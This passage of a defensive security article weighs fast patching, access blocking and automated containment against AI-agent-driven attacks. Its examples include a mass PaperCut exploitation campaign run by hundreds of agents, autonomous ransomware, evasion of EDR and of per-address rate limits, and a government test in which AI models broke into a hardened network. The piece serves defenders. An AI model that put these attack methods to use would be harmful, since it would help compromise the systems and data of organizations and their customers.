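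Slow repairs may well be the bigger problem in many companies. CrowdStrike rarely found that its clients lacked tools, and most had scanners. Its consultants still routinely found critical vulnerabilities that had been open for weeks or months, often on important servers that outsiders could reach. The clients' scanners already covered many of these machines, so a longer list of vulnerabilities or more frequent scans would have helped little.

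## The case for patching within hours

Some security specialists think that slow patching, which CrowdStrike's consultants repeatedly found, is now the main danger. They worry most about software that has to stay reachable from the internet, such as an online shop or a VPN gateway. When the manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers can study it, and AI has shortened the time they need to turn it into a working attack. A company that allows itself 7 or 30 days to patch may finish after attackers have already broken in and left. These specialists therefore think the most urgent fixes should be installed within hours.

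### The patch window

Four events determine how long a system is in danger. Someone, usually the manufacturer, discloses the flaw, usually along with a fix, or patch. Someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Attackers start running the exploit against every vulnerable system they can find. Finally, the system's owner installs the patch. The patch window is the time from when attackers can first use the flaw to when a given system is patched, so two companies with the same software can have very different windows.

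Attackers sometimes have an exploit for a flaw before the manufacturer has a patch. Security specialists call this kind of flaw a zero-day.

A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of the software, and the flaw is probably close to whatever the manufacturer changed. Turning that change into an exploit used to take a skilled person, but language models can read the code quickly and then write and test exploits. Blake wrote in *The vulnerability crisis* in June 2026 that attackers were doing this within a day of a patch's publication, down from four days five months earlier. He works for Cohesity, which sells data recovery products, so his figures may exaggerate the danger. The American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), said more cautiously that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have.

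If day 0 is the day the patch comes out, the time a system spends exposed to attack is:

exposed days = day of repair − day attacks begin

A result of zero or less means the owner finished in time.

| Day of repair | Attacks begin on day 4 | Attacks begin on day 1 | Attacks begin 4 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 days | 29 days | 34 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 6 days | 11 days |
| 3 | None | 2 days | 7 days |
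| 0 | None | None | 4 days |

When attacks begin four days before a patch is released, even an owner who installs it immediately has been exposed for those four days. Faster patching shortens the exposure after release, but only blocking access or filtering traffic can prevent the exposure before it.

Many companies install updates on one fixed day each month. If patches come out at random times, about 4 in 30 of them, or 13%, will appear in the four days before that date, and the rest will be installed more than four days after release.

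Actual repairs often take even longer. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quoted CISA officials citing figures from the telecoms company Verizon. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median full fix took 43 days, which would mean 39 days of exposure if attacks began on day 4.

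### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software for managing an organization's printers. At the end of August 2026, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut servers. GreyNoise, which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, described the attack in detail in *Agents Gone Wild* and published the attacker's timeline. PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) gives the dates of the patches.

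| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut publishes its bulletin | 27 August, by 10:00 | At least 6 hours before |
| First emergency patch | 27 August, 16:10 | – |
| Second emergency patch | 28 August, 10:42 | 18.5 hours |
| The attacker starts work | 31 August, 14:44 | 3 days 22.5 hours |
| First break-in | 31 August, 18:39 | 4 days 2.5 hours |
| Third emergency patch | 1 September, 08:22 | 4 days 16 hours |
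| The agents begin the mass campaign | 1 September, 08:30 | 4 days 16 hours |
| Last break-in GreyNoise recorded | 2 September, 15:45 | 5 days 23.5 hours |
| Fully tested release | 10 September, 04:00 | 13 days 12 hours |

GreyNoise's figure of just under four hours is the time from the attacker's empty workspace to the first break-in, not the time since disclosure, which was four days earlier. In those hours the attacker downloaded the software versions from before and after the patch, compared them, developed exploits and built a practice network. The attacker also searched for other people's published exploits, so it isn't clear how much of the speed came from AI.

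The speed of the mass campaign is stronger evidence for patching within hours. The agents got into 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had compromised at least 440 servers, and GreyNoise identified 395 victim organizations in 48 countries. Fifteen of the servers were in Australia, 12 in Taiwan, 11 in Singapore and 2 in Japan.

These times make the 7-day schedule look worse than the formula does. The whole campaign was over within six days of the first patch, so a company that patched on day 7 was as late for this attacker as one that patched on day 30, even though the formula gives them three and 26 days of exposure. Patching on day 7 was still better against other attackers, since PaperCut said on 10 September that attackers were still targeting unpatched servers on the internet.

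A company that patched within three days was probably in time, as was one that waited out the weekend and patched on Monday morning, Asian time, about 15 hours before the attacker started work. This assumes that the second patch stopped the attacker's exploit. That isn't certain, because PaperCut said its third patch closed further routes that attackers were using.

The campaign is therefore better evidence for patching within three days than within hours. Other evidence does support patching within hours. CJ Moses, who writes about threat research on Amazon's security blog, reported that attackers tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in the web software React, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

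Patching within hours would not have protected PaperCut's first victims. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL (2026), noted that attackers were exploiting the software before an update existed.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that 70% of websites use it. On 21 October the PHP team released patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

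Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and Moses reported that someone had tried PHP2Shell on one of them on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. The attempt came through a commercial anonymization network, so its source does not show who made it or whether they used AI. The people preparing the patches were still keeping the flaws secret under an embargo, so only general protections already in place could have helped website owners.

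Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Riley (2026) reported millions of attempts in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, but in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Fadilpašić (2026) described the attackers' success as limited. Quick patching may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit reliably, and the number of attempts is consistent with both explanations.

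*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. Firewalls can contain PHP without their owners knowing, and owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply the update.

Finding the software also took time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. With an up-to-date list of exposed systems, they would have known at least whether they ran PHP.

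### Blocking access until the patch is in

PaperCut told customers with internet-facing servers to immediately restrict access to trusted addresses, such as those inside their own network. ThaiCERT's *PaperCut Warns of Zero-Day Vulnerability in NG and MF Actively Exploited* (2026) repeated this advice in Thailand on 28 August. The advice suits print servers because few people outside the building need to reach them. PaperCut made no patch for version 23 or earlier, so restricting access was the only protection for customers on those versions until they could upgrade.

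An online shop has to accept requests from strangers, but it can filter them with a web application firewall, which inspects each request before it reaches the server and drops any that resemble an attack. GreyNoise saw a Cloudflare firewall stop the PaperCut attacker at one target. These firewalls work less well if an attacker can rewrite the request so that it no longer resembles an attack.

A team can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature instead. Before the PHP patches arrived, the developer Vincent Schmalbach suggested two ways to reduce the risk for a few hours: turning off a function that tracks uploads, and refusing the type of request browsers use to send files, which would stop visitors from uploading anything. When someone else suggested that turning off upload tracking might be enough, Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, replied that "the only mitigation is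 patching / upgrading PHP". Owners who couldn't rely on a workaround could take the whole site offline, and some did. An afternoon offline does a school little harm, but a shop loses the day's sales.

The security company watchTowr argues that blocking should be a main part of the response rather than a fallback. In its experience, the organizations that come through unharmed can find their exposed systems at once, block the attack at the network, and then patch safely, even if they aren't the fastest to patch. watchTowr sells security services, but the PaperCut case supports its argument, because customers could block access in the hours before a patch was available. A temporary blocking rule can make the patch feel less urgent, and the team may never install it, so each rule should have an expiry date and a person responsible for it.

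Neither blocking nor patching removes an attacker who is already inside. NCSC-NL strongly advised organizations whose PaperCut servers had been reachable from the internet to look for signs of a break-in. PaperCut warned that attackers might delete these signs, so finding none does not rule out a break-in. If a customer suspects one, PaperCut recommends wiping the server, rebuilding it and restoring a backup from before the suspicious activity.

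Patching quickly can destroy evidence of a break-in, because restarting a server erases its memory. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance is to collect that evidence first and then patch, all within 24 hours after the flaw is added to the list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### What to patch first

No team can install every patch within hours, and the number of patches is likely to grow. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations to expect a surge in updates as AI tools discover more flaws, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*.

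In June 2026 CISA ordered American federal agencies to set priorities by asking four questions about each vulnerability:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The third question depends partly on whether the attack needs a login, since an attack is harder to automate if the attacker must first obtain a password. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check for a break-in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least serious flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Inside Privacy notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, so blocking access can give the agency more time officially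 as well as in practice.

The order binds only federal agencies, but a company in Osaka or Jakarta can ask the same questions. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A company with 5,000 open vulnerabilities and the same proportions would have to fix 50 within three days and could leave 3,000 until the next upgrade. Those proportions come from a single agency, though, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

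The PaperCut flaws show how a team could apply the questions and still reach the wrong conclusion. One flaw let an outsider change certain settings without logging in, and the other let someone with administrator-level access run code on the server. An attacker who used the first to reach the second gained full control, but a team that assessed them separately could have concluded that neither gave an outsider that control.

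Lists of known exploited flaws also lag behind attackers. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. On 17 October, attackers were already exploiting PHP2Shell, which was not yet on the list and had no patch.

### Patches that break things

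Wiley Rein called CISA's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no record yet to show whether he is right.

A hurried patch can itself do damage. PaperCut's early patches broke some customers' single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, and stopped some card readers' databases from working with older drivers. PaperCut fixed both problems in its third patch. SC Media's *PaperCut issues emergency patches for actively exploited critical vulnerability* (2026) reported that the second patch addressed ways to bypass the first, so customers who acted fastest had to install three patches in five days. The emergency versions also had the same version number as the unpatched software, which made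 it harder to confirm that a server was safe.

NCSC Ireland, the national cybersecurity centre, advised installing the PaperCut updates "with the highest priority, after thorough testing". In a case like this, speed and thorough testing conflict. PaperCut finished its own full testing on 10 September, more than a week after the last break-in GreyNoise recorded.

A rough calculation helps a team decide how urgent a patch is on a given server. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rushed patch has a 10% chance of causing a $20,000 outage, an expected cost of $2,000. If waiting a week adds a 5% chance of a $500,000 breach on an internet-facing server, the expected cost of waiting is $25,000, and the team should patch now. If waiting adds only a 0.1% chance of that breach on an internal server, the expected cost of waiting is $500, and it makes sense to test the patch first.

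Edge devices need fast patching because they face the internet, but updating them can cut off remote workers. A company with two VPN gateways can update one while the other carries the traffic.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad patch. A retailer with 100 branch routers could update five, check that the tills and phones still work, update 25 more, and finish the rest overnight. A fault found in the first group would then affect five shops instead of 100. A one-day rollout would have fitted easily into the four days before the PaperCut attacker started. If attackers are already active, the team needs to block access to the last routers in the queue until they are patched.

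Sophos, which makes firewalls, recommends automatic updates for devices that support them and wants companies to measure patching time at the network's edge in hours. Automatic updates suit small offices with no technical staff, which often wouldn't update their devices otherwise. But companies can't test these updates first, and a faulty one could reach every branch at about the same time. A larger company may prefer to leave automatic updates on in its branches and update its main gateway by hand.

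Sophos also recommends a fast track for critical patches that bypasses the normal maintenance schedule. Managers can agree in advance which services the team may interrupt, for how long, and who decides, so that nobody has to find a director in the middle of the night. Patches often come out at night in Asia. The PHP patches were due at 11 p.m. in Japan, and PaperCut's first patch came out there at 1:10 a.m. A Japanese company that waited until 9 a.m. to install the PHP patches lost ten hours. A small firm with nobody on call could at least let whoever sees the warning first block outside access, then install the patch in the morning.

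## The case for automatic detection and containment

A company with nobody on call at 1 a.m. has nobody to install a patch or read a security alert at that hour. Some security companies therefore want software to detect an intrusion and begin containing it by cutting off the affected account, machine or part of the network so that the attacker can't go further. They assume that some attackers will get in whatever a team does. That is hard to dispute, since the first victims of the PaperCut attacks had no patch to install and few companies know everything they have on the internet.

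### The argument from speed

Trend Micro argued in August that defenders who wait for a person to analyse an attack and choose a response will act too late. One of its examples was JADEPUFFER, reputedly the first autonomous ransomware, revealed in July 2026. An AI agent ran the attack from the break-in to the ransom note, including stealing credentials, gaining more privileges and destroying data. When a step failed, the agent worked out why and tried again within tens of seconds, so blocking a single step gains a defender very little time.

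In May, Trend Micro's *自律型AIによる攻撃は始まっている* (2026) described how defenders lose time getting approval and making a decision after they detect an intrusion. In that time, an agent may spread through the network and copy the data out.

Suppose software raises an alert 2 minutes after a break-in. An analyst opens it 40 minutes later, spends 15 minutes getting permission to isolate the machine, and needs 3 minutes to do it, so the attacker has had an hour. Faster detection could save at most 2 of those 60 minutes, but letting software make the first decision would save the 55 minutes spent waiting for people.

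The May article cites a 2025 experiment by Janjusevic and colleagues in which an AI system took control of a simulated company network in under an hour without human help. A simulation is a weak guide to how long a real network would take. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a real attack. A team that responded within an hour might have prevented much of the damage, but if a similar attack began at 10 p.m., it would be over by 4 a.m., before most offices open.

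One attacker can also keep many defenders busy. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organizations in 11 countries. The targets included Taiwan's emergency services. An analyst who reads alerts one at a time will fall behind if several agents attack the same company at once.

Trend Micro sells the automation it recommends, but others share its concern about speed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also gave advice on defending against "machine-speed intrusions". Steve Wallin of IBM, interviewed for Townsend's *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (2026), put more weight on zero trust, resilience and recovery. Under zero trust, systems check every request for access, even one from inside the company's network. This limits what an intruder can reach, which helps even if nobody notices the intruder for a week.

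### Signs of an agent in the logs

The most detailed published example from Japan is in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* by Cyber Security Cloud (2026), a web security company. The company searched its records of traffic to customers' websites, starting from two IP addresses that another company had linked to the autumn's data leaks. It found an attacker who had sent more than 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, and who had done something similar several times.

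One attacker first tried SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form in the hope that the server will run them. When this failed to get past the login page, the attacker logged in with an account that seemed to have been prepared in advance and tried again from inside, which also failed. On a site with a loyalty scheme, the attacker then looked for a way to take other customers' points. The attacker left after trying everything once, and the company did not see them return to the same site on another day.

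An analyst who opened the alert an hour later would have been too late to interrupt any of this. Many automatic defences would have missed it because the attacker averaged fewer than four requests per address. A rule that blocks any address after 100 requests a minute, for example, would never have triggered. The company could link the addresses only because the attacker had reused an identifier in the requests. Limits on each account, or on a sensitive function such as transferring points, are harder to avoid by changing address.

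The server's replies are a better place to look. An attacker who tries many things gets many errors, so Cyber Security Cloud suggests first finding the hours with unusually many error codes. It also suggests checking reply sizes. A login page often sends a reply of the same size after every failed attempt, so a different size may mean something else happened, and a very large reply may contain stolen data.

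The table lists signs that a team can look for, with harmless events that can produce them.

| Sign | Why an agent might leave it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of probe in quick succession | It changes method when one fails | A tester the company has hired |
| The same sequence of steps on several systems | The platform repeats its workflow on each target | The company's own scanner |
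| A server connects to an unfamiliar address just after a web request | The request made the server contact the attacker | A link preview or a new payment service |
| A new administrator account just after a web request | The attacker wants a way back in | Planned maintenance |
| Someone uses a decoy password | The agent tries credentials it has found | Almost none |

Outbound connections deserve particular attention because they can show that a probe has worked. On one attack server, JPCERT/CC found a script that seemed to test for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server fetch an address the outsider chooses. The script responded with a redirect. A server that checks only the first address might follow the redirect to a system inside the company, so JPCERT/CC recommends checking the destination again after any redirect.

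LAC (2026), a Japanese security company, featured a related sign in its August report, traffic to random-looking subdomains. An attacker makes up a name under a domain they control and puts it in a request to the target's server. If the server looks up that name, the attacker sees the lookup and learns that the server probably has the flaw they are testing for, even if the web page shows nothing unusual. The target can find the same name in its lookup records. Some ordinary cloud services also use random-looking names, so the name alone is weak evidence of an attack.

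A list of known malicious addresses won't catch every suspicious connection. In the first half of 2026, TrendAI found attackers sending commands through OneDrive and draft emails, which many companies use every day. A simpler defence is to let each server connect only to what it needs. If an online shop's server needs only a payment company and a source of updates, a firewall can block all other outbound connections, so no software has to detect which ones are hostile.

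Decoy credentials also take little work to set up. A team puts a false user name and password in a configuration file or an old backup, makes sure they give access to nothing, and sets an alarm for anyone who tries them. Decoys suit the autumn's attacks because many of the attackers were stealing configuration files. A careful attacker may recognize a decoy or never find it, so the network isn't necessarily safe just because the alarm hasn't gone off.

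### GMO's inference before it found ARTEX

In a post on 14 October, GMO concluded from forensic logs, the records investigators examine after a break-in, that AI was probably involved. Five days later, it announced that it had found ARTEX on an attack server. The discovery allowed GMO to check its earlier conclusion.

*日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査* (Umebayashi, 2026) described two of the methods in that post. The attackers used AI to look for flaws in software versions that the published vulnerability information didn't mention, so an owner who checked only that information could have believed a system was safe. They also switched among hundreds of internet addresses to avoid being blocked. Daiki Fukumori, who heads GMO's cybercrime centre, thought the attackers had almost certainly used AI, based on research into telling human from AI attacks in logs.

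Evidence from the server later supported his inference. Most such inferences lack that support, but this is still only one success. Nobody has published how often the same reasoning would mistake a skilled person with good scripts for an AI agent. Cyber Security Cloud says its conclusion is a guess based on behaviour and that it found no direct trace of AI. Experts quoted in ITmedia's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) said that an outsider can't establish whether AI was used in any single incident, though they found it more natural to assume that it was.

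Whether a person or an agent sent the requests often matters little to the team under attack, which would want to stop the theft of customers' points either way. Inferring that it was an agent is useful mainly as a warning, because an agent that fails at the login page may try something else within seconds.

Fukumori also doubts that AI's ease of use fully explains the autumn's attacks. He thinks experienced attackers studied the mismatches between attack and defence, then used AI to exploit them. Spreading requests over hundreds of addresses fits his description, since many defences count requests per address. If he is right, defenders can't assume that everyone using these tools is a beginner.

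### New tools for each victim

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, patterns that identify a known malicious file. Researchers find the file at one victim, extract a pattern from it and send the pattern to everyone else. This works well when criminals use the same program against thousands of companies, but if an agent writes a new program for each company, the pattern from the first victim may match nothing at the second.

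The new programs used in the two SHADOW-AETHER campaigns, both in Latin America, were difficult to catch with signatures, but signatures could still catch the familiar programs that the attackers used alongside them. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found that autonomous agents used standard tools and left "distinct operational traces".

Some malware doesn't contain all of its instructions. Trend Micro's *AI駆動型マルウェアとは何か* (2025) explains that LAMEHUG and PromptLock send written requests to an AI model, which supplies part of the code while the malware is running. PromptLock used a model to write the code for tasks such as listing files, picking out the sensitive ones and encrypting them. The requests are stored in the malware, so a signature can still match them until the attacker rewords them.

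Behavioural detection monitors what programs and users do on a system. An agent can write a password stealer in countless ways, but the program still has to read the places where Windows stores passwords. Ransomware still has to change many files. TrendAI's report on the first half of 2026 describes an agent that scanned a network in Southeast Asia, collected credentials and tried passwords across many accounts. Each of those actions would be unusual on an ordinary office computer, whoever wrote the code. The report advises teams to shift detection towards behaviour on computers, in cloud services and in account use.

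Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this on individual computers. It records what programs do and can cut a computer off from the network, but attackers try to evade it. In the simulated network that Janjusevic and colleagues used, the AI system changed tactics as it went and avoided EDR. JPCERT/CC found traces of attempts to get around EDR on one attack server, though that server had no direct link to the autumn's data leaks. TrendAI also found attackers installing a legitimate but flawed driver, a program that runs deep inside Windows, and using it to blind EDR.

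Behavioural detection works better against new tools, but it is weaker when an attacker has a real administrator's password, because much of what the attacker then does looks like an administrator's normal work. A team can reduce the problem by having administrators work from a few designated computers, so that the same actions from anywhere else stand out. It should also treat a computer whose EDR suddenly stops reporting as a possible intrusion.

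### False alarms

Suppose a company's website handles a million sessions a day, and 10 of them are hostile. The company buys a detector that catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds excellent, but the results are:

real alarms = 10 × 99% = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the detector's alarms are real, even though it works properly. Harmless sessions outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

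If the company isolated its web server after every alarm, it would do so mistakenly once every 86 seconds on average, and the shop would hardly ever be open. Having people check all 1,010 alarms, at ten minutes each, would take about 168 hours of work a day. For half of this detector's alarms to be real, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

Combining signals can do much of that. Suppose the company acts only if a second signal, such as an unfamiliar outbound connection, confirms the first. Among the sessions the detector flags, the second signal appears in 90% of the hostile ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

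| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both signals, with different causes of error | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Both signals, often wrong about the same sessions | 8.9 | 200 | 4% |
| Decoy password | 2 | 0.03 | 98% |

The third row shows what happens if the second signal also appears in 20% of the false alarms. This is plausible because a hired tester or a badly written phone app can set off several alarms at once. Two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes if they use the same web requests, and less likely to if one uses a web log and the other uses a record of outbound connections.

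If the company requires both signals, it misses about one hostile session a day instead of one every ten days. It can still record sessions that trigger only the first signal and review them later. The last row, for the decoy password, assumes that 2 of the 10 attackers try it and that a staff member sets it off by mistake once a month. The decoy misses most attacks, but its alarms are reliable enough for the company to act on them almost without hesitation.

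The right response also depends on how many attackers are active. If a campaign like the one against PaperCut raised the number of hostile sessions from 10 to 1,000, the first detector would raise 990 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about half its alarms would be real. A company could reasonably let its software act more aggressively for a few days after attackers start using a new flaw, then return to the usual settings.

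Isolation also becomes more practical when the software evaluates fewer things. If the same 0.1% error rate applied once a day to each of 10,000 office computers, the company would wrongly isolate 10 computers a day. That would inconvenience ten people, but most companies could tolerate it.

### What software can safely cut off

A false alarm does little harm if the response is small and easy to undo. With the first detector, asking every flagged visitor to log in again would inconvenience about 1,000 people out of a million, most of them only briefly. Small, reversible responses are the best answer to false alarms because they don't require a much better detector.

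| Step | Who feels a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| End a session | One user, who logs in again | Software |
| Revoke one person's credentials | One user, until staff confirm who it is | Software, if help is available quickly |
| Isolate an office computer | One user | Software, in most cases |
| Revoke a program's credentials | Everyone who relies on the program | A person |
| Isolate an important server | Everyone who uses it | A person, unless managers have agreed otherwise |
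| Close a network segment | A department or a whole site | A person |

An attacker who has the password can log back in after the team ends a session, and changing the password doesn't always end sessions that are already open, so the team has to do both. It also has to cancel any keys that let programs use the account. If software finds credentials for sale, it can revoke them before an attack begins. The security expert Motoki Nishio told @IT, in *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026), that credentials for almost all of the companies hit in the autumn had gone on sale just beforehand. Criminals sell so many credentials that some of these may have been unrelated to the attacks, but revoking them would have been sensible anyway.

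Isolating a computer should leave it switched on and connected only to the security team, so that investigators can still examine its memory. Isolation doesn't prevent the attacker from using passwords already stolen from that computer. Closing a segment, which means blocking traffic between one part of the network and the rest, can stop an attacker who has reached several machines. But it could also halt production in a factory or cut nurses off from patients' records in a hospital, so someone who understands the work has to decide whether to do it.

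Disruptive steps are still sometimes justified. On 27 October, GMO Internet Group asked customers of a rented desktop service for automated currency trading to back up their data and switch off their desktops by noon. Someone who appeared to be the attacker had threatened to publish customer information and launch ransomware at that hour, according to Umebayashi (2026), *GMO、PCのバックアップと電源オフ呼びかけ*. The report doesn't say that AI was involved. Customers who rely on a program to trade for them have good reason not to switch it off, and no company would want a detector with a 1% success rate to give that instruction.

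People can also hesitate for too long. Okada (2026), in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ*, reported GMO's explanation for failing to prevent an attack. GMO said its own security testers had pointed out the problem, but it had moved cautiously because it was weighing the effect on its services and other priorities. The delay was in making a repair rather than in containment, but an analyst who wants to isolate a busy server at night faces the same trade-off with much less time.

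Managers can make some of these decisions in advance. They might allow software to isolate a file server if someone uses a decoy password and the server starts changing thousands of files, but require a person's approval if only one of these happens. They can also set automatic blocks to expire after 30 minutes unless someone extends them, which limits the damage from mistaken blocks. A longer block may be safer for a small firm with no one on duty overnight, since an attacker's agent can wait for a short one to end.

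Attackers can turn automatic containment against the organization using it. If five wrong passwords suspend an account, anyone who knows the directors' user names can lock them all out. Slowing repeated attempts or asking for a second factor is usually better than suspending the account. The team also needs a protected emergency account so that its own software can't lock it out during an attack.

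### Limiting the harm when detection is late

Some attackers will get past the detector, and others will finish before anyone responds. Segmentation limits how far they can go. If 500 computers share one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to reach the other 499. If the company divides the computers into ten equal segments and blocks unnecessary traffic between segments, the intruder can at first reach only 49 others. An administrator's password that works everywhere would undo much of that protection, so each segment needs its own administrator password. TrendAI gives particular priority to separating networks that control physical equipment and taking that equipment off the public internet.

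Limited privileges can also give defenders more time. If a program needs to look up customers one at a time, the database can limit it to reading 100 records a minute. Copying a million records would then take almost seven days, however fast an attacker's agent works, and a team that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings would have a fair chance of noticing. Without the limit, the attacker might copy everything in minutes. Slowing the attacker is probably the most neglected answer to the argument from speed.

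Data that a company has deleted can't be stolen from it. Toshio Nawa, another of the experts @IT interviewed, warned that information left in systems no longer in use leads to harm. If a shop keeps eight years of orders but needs only two, and its sales have been steady, deleting the rest would reduce the number of orders at risk by 75%. The shop also has to delete them from old test systems and exports. The law may require it to keep some records for longer.

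Offline backups protect against an agent like JADEPUFFER's that destroys data. At least one copy should be out of reach of every account on the network, for example on a disconnected drive. A company that makes this copy weekly could lose up to a week of work, while a daily copy would limit the loss to about a day. Backups don't help with stolen data, and a restored server still has the flaw that let the attacker in, so the team has to fix that flaw before the server goes back online.

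## Where the three views part, and what the evidence says

The three views share most of their measures. People who want patches installed within hours don't object to changing default passwords, for example, and people who want automatic containment still install patches. The views differ over what a team with limited time, such as one free day a week, should do first. The right answer depends on four disputed points: whether good practice would have stopped the autumn's attacks, whether people respond too slowly, whether smaller organizations can do the work, and whether the attackers that researchers have studied are typical.

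### Would good practice have stopped the attacks?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no security product to sell, provides the best support for removing known openings first. On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement on the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin quoted the NCSC as saying that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The AI tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. Still, Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

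The statement covers incidents known to a British agency, but it is relevant to Asia because it singled out ARTEX, a tool that attackers also used in Japan and South Korea.

The evidence on the other side is that the attacks on PaperCut's first victims and the attacks with PHP2Shell came before patches existed. Whether they contradict the NCSC depends on what counts as best practice. If it includes keeping print servers off the public internet, following it would probably have protected most of PaperCut's first victims. PHP is a harder case because the public has to be able to reach an online shop's server.

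"Nearly everything" also refers to the number of incidents, and a few incidents can do much of the harm. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites figures from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Organizations reported 2,094 cases of unauthorized access between 1 April and 16 October, and six of those cases each leaked data on more than 10 million people. Those six are 0.3% of the reports but account for at least 60 million of the roughly 260 million people affected, or 23%, though the total counts some people more than once. The figures don't cover how the attackers got in. But if attackers used a flaw with no patch in one or two of the six cases, good practice could prevent nearly all incidents and still miss a large share of the harm.

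A week after the NCSC's statement, a test raised doubts about how long good practice will be enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had built Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

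According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network had separate account systems for the corporate, management and research departments, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protection software on its computers. The NCSC helped review the design. Each model started with a computer full of hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no account. Its goal was to take control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had not planted a way in. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

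The network fell short of good practice in some ways. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, which protects login data stored in Windows, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The latest patches installed dated from before September. A supporter of the first view could fairly count the router mistake as another basic weakness, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the models still had to defeat the hardened services behind the router.

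The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. This response combines the first two views. It is also compatible with the November statement, which described attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while AISI tested two of the strongest models with their safeguards off. Good practice seems to have been enough against most of this autumn's attackers, but that could change as the models available to them improve.

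National centres could largely settle the point by publishing three facts about each incident: whether a patch existed when the attacker got in, whether outsiders needed access to the system, and whether the owner knew they could reach it. Detection and containment would deserve priority if many break-ins came through flaws that had no patch yet, in systems that had to be public. If most came through systems the owner had forgotten, the evidence would favour keeping a better list of what outsiders can reach.

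### Are people too slow to respond?

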